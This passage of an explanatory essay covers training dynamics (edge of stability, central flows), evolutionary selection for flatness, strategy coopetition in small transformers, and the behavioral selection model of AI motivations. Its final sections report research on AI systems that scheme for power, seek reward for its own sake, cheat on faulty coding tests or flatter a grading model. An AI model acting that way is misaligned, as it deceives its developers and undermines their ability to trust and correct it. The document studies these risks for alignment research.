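Steps can also be too large for this approximation. In a direction with curvature *S*, each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − η*S*, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and *S* is 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so each step moves the weights to the opposite side of the valley and 10% farther from the floor. The steps grow in this way whenever *S* exceeds 2/η, which here is 20.

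Near a solution of the two-weight network, the sharpest curvature is *w*₁² + *w*₂², or about 25 at (5, 0.21). With a step size of 0.1, the loss climbs from about 0.001 to more than 8 as the weights jump from side to side, then falls almost to zero. After about 20 steps, the weights settle near (3.57, 0.28). The jumps have moved them to a flatter part of the valley, where the sharpest curvature is only 12.8.

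*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why this happens in large networks. The sharpest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, for reasons not yet understood. Jumps then push it back down, and it hovers around that value, in a regime called the edge of stability. Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises in this regime, where Barrett and Dherin's formula fails. Cohen and colleagues found that even before training reaches the edge, the formula improved their predictions only slightly.

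Their own approach follows the average path through the jumps. Let *x* be the distance from that path in the sharpest direction, *u*, at a given moment. Then

slope at the actual weights ≈ slope at the average weights + *xSu* + ½*x*² × (slope of *S*)

Jumps to either side cancel in the middle term, because *x* averages zero, but not in the last term, because *x*² is never negative. On average, training therefore also moves toward lower curvature, and more strongly when the jumps are larger.

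When the weights jump in several directions at once, the average path follows the loss plus the penalty

½ × sum over all pairs of weights of (*H*ᵢⱼ × covariance of weights *i* and *j*)

When two weights jump together, their interaction therefore contributes to the penalty. An evolution strategy with a small cloud of altered copies follows nearly the same expression. If the two weights of the small network varied independently with variance σ², the penalty would add σ²*w*₁ to the slope for *w*₁, just as the cloud did. So a single training run samples more than one background, but only in the few directions in which the weights jump.

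Cohen and colleagues calculate the size of the jumps by finding the one value that holds the curvature at its limit of 2/η, where η is the step size. The resulting path, called the central flow, follows gradient flow but leaves out any movement that would push the curvature above that limit. A larger step size therefore speeds up training but confines it to flatter regions.

These predictions were tested on several types of network. In one image-recognition network trained with a step size of 0.01, the sharpest curvature reached its limit of 200 around step 2,900, and a second direction reached it around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. The central flow also predicted the variance of the jumps in three directions at once. This is strong evidence for the theory because it had to predict the path of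 a real network's weights, not just the final loss.

The derivation is informal, however, and covers only training that uses all the examples at every step. The predictions get worse with very large steps and with the type of loss language models normally use. Similar jumps occur in mini-batch training, but Cohen and colleagues leave the theory for that case as an open problem.

### Survival of the flattest

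Evolution can also favour flatness. Suppose one genotype leaves 2 offspring and another leaves 1.5, and harmful mutations prevent an offspring from reproducing. At a low mutation rate, 90 percent of the first genotype's offspring and 97 percent of the second's might escape harm, leaving 1.8 and about 1.46 healthy offspring. At a higher rate, the shares might be 50 and 80 percent, leaving 1.0 and 1.2. The less fertile genotype then wins because a larger share of its mutants can still reproduce.

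Claus Wilke and colleagues showed this in 2001 with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for processing time. Programs that had evolved at low mutation rates copied themselves faster, but at high mutation rates they lost to slower programs that tolerated mutations better.

A genotype is flat because of how all its genes work together, so selection for flatness is selection on combinations. In evolution, this happens because damaged offspring die out. In training, a single network moves toward flatter regions because its gradient changes as it takes steps. These steps mostly test the sharpest directions, while mutations test many, so a network that training has made flat in this way may still be fragile to other changes.

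Flatness may also make no difference to behaviour. The two-weight network gives the same outputs at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so preferring the flatter solution changes only the network's weights. A researcher who wants to predict behaviour from flatness has to show that flatter solutions to the task also compute something different from sharper ones.

### Strategies that compete and cooperate

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied a network in which competing strategies did compute different things. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained two pictures with their labels, followed by a third for the network to label. The third picture always showed the same character as one of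 the first two, usually in different handwriting. Each of the 12,800 characters kept its label throughout training.

The network could therefore find the matching picture in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it could memorize the label for each character. To find out which it did, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in a sequence. A network that relied on the sequence would give the swapped label, and one that relied on memory would give the original.

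In-context learning appeared first and then faded. A hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the network used its memory to pick one of the two labels in the sequence and then copied that label. If the correct label was missing from the sequence, the network did little better than chance. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the network came to rely more on the hybrid.

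The network had two layers. The strategies shared the second layer, which copied a label to the output, but differed in the first. For in-context learning, the first layer attached information about each picture to the label after it, whereas for the hybrid it processed each label by itself. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different stages of training. Giving earlier versions of the network the final second layer hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer during training, the network's strategy stopped changing.

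The shared layer explains how in-context learning could appear even though it later lost out to the hybrid strategy. Singh and colleagues trained new networks on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning would work. These networks got stuck for a long time. When they were given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy, in-context learning appeared quickly.

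That second layer might have kept traces of the earlier in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained only on data suited to the hybrid. Second layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Training on the hybrid thus produced a second layer that in-context learning could use, but further training made that layer too specialized. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

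They reproduced the pattern with a simple loss function, in which one strategy needs components *a*, *b* and *c*, and the other needs *d*, *b* and *c*:

loss = (error of first strategy + μ) × (error of second strategy) + α × (size of *a*)² × (size of *d*)²

The strategies cooperate through *b* and *c*, but the last term makes *a* and *d* compete. The first strategy starts faster because *a* has only 20 numbers to learn, while *d* has 160. But if μ is above zero, the first strategy cannot eliminate the loss by itself, and the second eventually replaces it. In simulations, *a* grew almost to its target and then returned to zero.

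If μ is zero, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that in-context learning would persist if it worked as well as the hybrid. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching picture in each sequence identical to the one the network had to label, and in-context learning did persist. The same change also preserved in-context learning in a 12-layer network, but that test is less conclusive because in-context learning fades very slowly at that size.

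The layer swaps are good causal evidence that whole mechanisms cooperated and competed, at least in the small network, but every update still used a separate slope for each weight. The simple loss function is weaker evidence because the researchers built it to reproduce the pattern, though an experiment it led them to try succeeded, which supports it.

### Do larger units evolve?

Some researchers go further and suggest that combinations can themselves become units of selection. Cells that once lived alone became parts of animals and plants. Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, point out that selection on whole organisms can't explain how this change began, because the whole organisms did not exist yet. They hypothesize that selection on the parts gradually organized the relationships between them, much as training organizes the connections in a deep network. Under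 this hypothesis, a new individual requires the parts to affect the outcome in a way that no sum of their separate effects can reproduce, as in the matching pairs of alleles.

The essay *Fruit of Preterition* develops a related idea called coalitional Darwinism, which starts from the noise in selection. In a population of *N* organisms, selection can reliably favour or remove a variant only if its effect on fitness is at least about 1/*N*, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 organisms. If a chemical pathway in a cell affects fitness by 0.00002 through one process, whether it persists would depend mostly on chance. If the pathway instead acts through a central hub that controls ten such processes, its total effect may reach 0.0002, which is above the threshold.

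The pathway loses fine control over each process, but selection can now improve it. The essay suggests that this helps explain why many biological networks have a bowtie shape, in which a narrow core connects many inputs and outputs. It calls the connected pathways a "coalition of the invisible". As selection improves these pathways, the core becomes harder to replace.

Coalitions can contain conflict as well. If a part gains *s* in fitness by doing *r* × *s* of damage to the whole, the essay estimates that this behaviour can evolve and persist when

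1 ÷ (population of parts) ≤ *s* ≤ 1 ÷ (*r* × population of wholes)

With a million parts, 10,000 wholes and *r* = 1, selection among the parts can act on gains between 0.000001 and 0.0001, but the damage they cause is too small for selection among the wholes to act on.

A related idea, selection for selectability, concerns environments that keep changing. If conditions alternate between favouring tall plants with thick leaves and short plants with thin ones, a lineage in which one mutation changes both traits can adapt faster than one that needs several mutations. Over many changes, selection may favour genomes whose common mutations match the common changes in the environment. The proposed counterpart in a network is that training changes both the network's outputs and which outputs later training steps can easily change.

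Critics doubt that such changes in biology often spread because they make other genes easier to select. A variant with this effect usually has to be useful immediately, or recombination may separate it from the genes it helps. The objection is weaker for asexual populations, which pass on whole genomes and are closer to ordinary training. Supporters accept that selection rarely favors changes that reduce present fitness but improve future adaptability, and they rely mainly on changes that reduce present fitness little or not at all.

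The noise threshold is standard population genetics, and the rest is much more speculative. *Fruit of Preterition* calls one of its derivations very heuristic and says only that such effects can exist in principle. It doesn't derive a threshold for neural networks, and transferring the one from population genetics would be difficult. In the parity experiments, slopes too small to notice in a single mini-batch added up over thousands of steps until the network learned the rule. The results on shared layers are better evidence that mechanisms inside a network can support each other, but they don't show that the mechanisms reproduce or form new individuals.

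### Which motivations does training reinforce?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies selection to an AI's behaviour instead of its weights. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, so Mallen and Shlegeris ask which patterns cause behaviour that increases their own influence. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions the AI expects to lead to a certain result. The term describes the AI's behaviour and implies nothing about how the network represents its aims.

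To compare motivations, they draw a diagram of causes and effects that runs from the AI's actions, through reward, to the influence each pattern has when people use the finished AI. In a simple case, a coding AI earns reward for passing tests and for impressing a second model that grades its work. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

| Motivation | Aim | Why training would reinforce it | Likely behaviour in use |
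|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward itself, or influence over the AI's future behaviour | The aim is a direct cause of reinforcement, or reinforcement itself | Continues to follow local incentives |
| Scheming | A long-term goal, such as gaining power for some other purpose | Good scores help the AI reach a position where it can pursue the goal | Seeks power when it can |
| A "kludge" of motives | Many narrow aims, such as passing tests and flattering the grader | Each aim earns reward in its own situations | Depends on the aims, and may resemble training |

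Developers usually intend a different motivation, such as following instructions. If breaking an instruction sometimes earns more reward, the intended motivation is at a disadvantage. Developers can correct the reward or, as in inoculation prompting, change the instructions to permit the behavior that the reward encourages.

Suppose that 5 of 100 coding tasks have a faulty test. One circuit in the network favours code that passes the test, and another favours correct code. Each circuit gets a push of +1 when the code it favours earns reward and −1 when it doesn't. The average push is +1 for the first circuit and +0.9 for the second, so training initially strengthens both. If no tests were faulty, both aims would earn the same reward and the pushes would be equal. The outcome could then depend on which circuit started out stronger, as with the two routes of three weights.

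Mallen and Shlegeris's term "implicit priors" covers starting advantages of this kind. A model's earlier training on text makes some motivations more likely than others, and simple or fast computations may also have an advantage. They add that the long-term goals that lead to scheming far outnumber the versions of fitness-seeking, and that this would favour scheming. One commenter objects that counting goals this way is invalid without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound because the number of possible goals doesn't show how likely training is to reach any of them.

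Other commenters noted that AIs may keep learning after release, and that developers also shape motivations by training on written descriptions of good character. According to the replies, the diagram can include both, although this makes it more complicated. The most serious omission is reflection, in which an AI reconsiders its own aims. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) concedes that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations.

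The order of events in training can also matter, because an AI penalized early on for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't predict motivations well if training depends heavily on its history in this way. History did matter in the network that learned in context, where in-context learning no longer appeared once the hybrid was fully formed, even on data that normally produced it.

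*Physics of RL* (2026) makes part of the argument more formal. It uses simplified models to show why varied training tasks could favour a general pattern such as reward-seeking, provided that what the AI learns in one task carries over to others. It adds that some motivations may prevail because they help the AI learn faster. These arguments identify conditions that would favour a motivation, but whether real training meets them is an empirical question.

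### From slopes to goals

The slopes at each step determine the update exactly, at least in plain gradient descent. If engineers knew the starting weights, the data and every random choice, they could repeat the run and get the same network. But they can't tell from the slopes alone which mechanism the weights will eventually form, let alone what the AI will aim for in new situations. For that, they also need to know how the weights interact, which mechanisms already exist, and in which situations the AI's possible aims would lead to different actions.

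Good behaviour in training doesn't show which objective a system is pursuing, either. *From personas to intentions* points out that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input and still pursue different objectives. Likewise, an AI that cheats on coding tests may want reward in general, or may only have learned a few narrow habits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* considers the first possibility more worrying, because a more capable AI that wanted reward would have reason to find new ways of getting it.

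Tests can sometimes separate such possibilities. Singh and colleagues studied two strategies that both gave correct answers on the training data, and they found out which one the network was using by swapping two labels. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest a similar test for motivations, in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that seeks reward would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then retrain it. An AI that seeks lasting influence would have reason to refuse, as would an AI with the motivation its developers intended, so this test would not distinguish between them.
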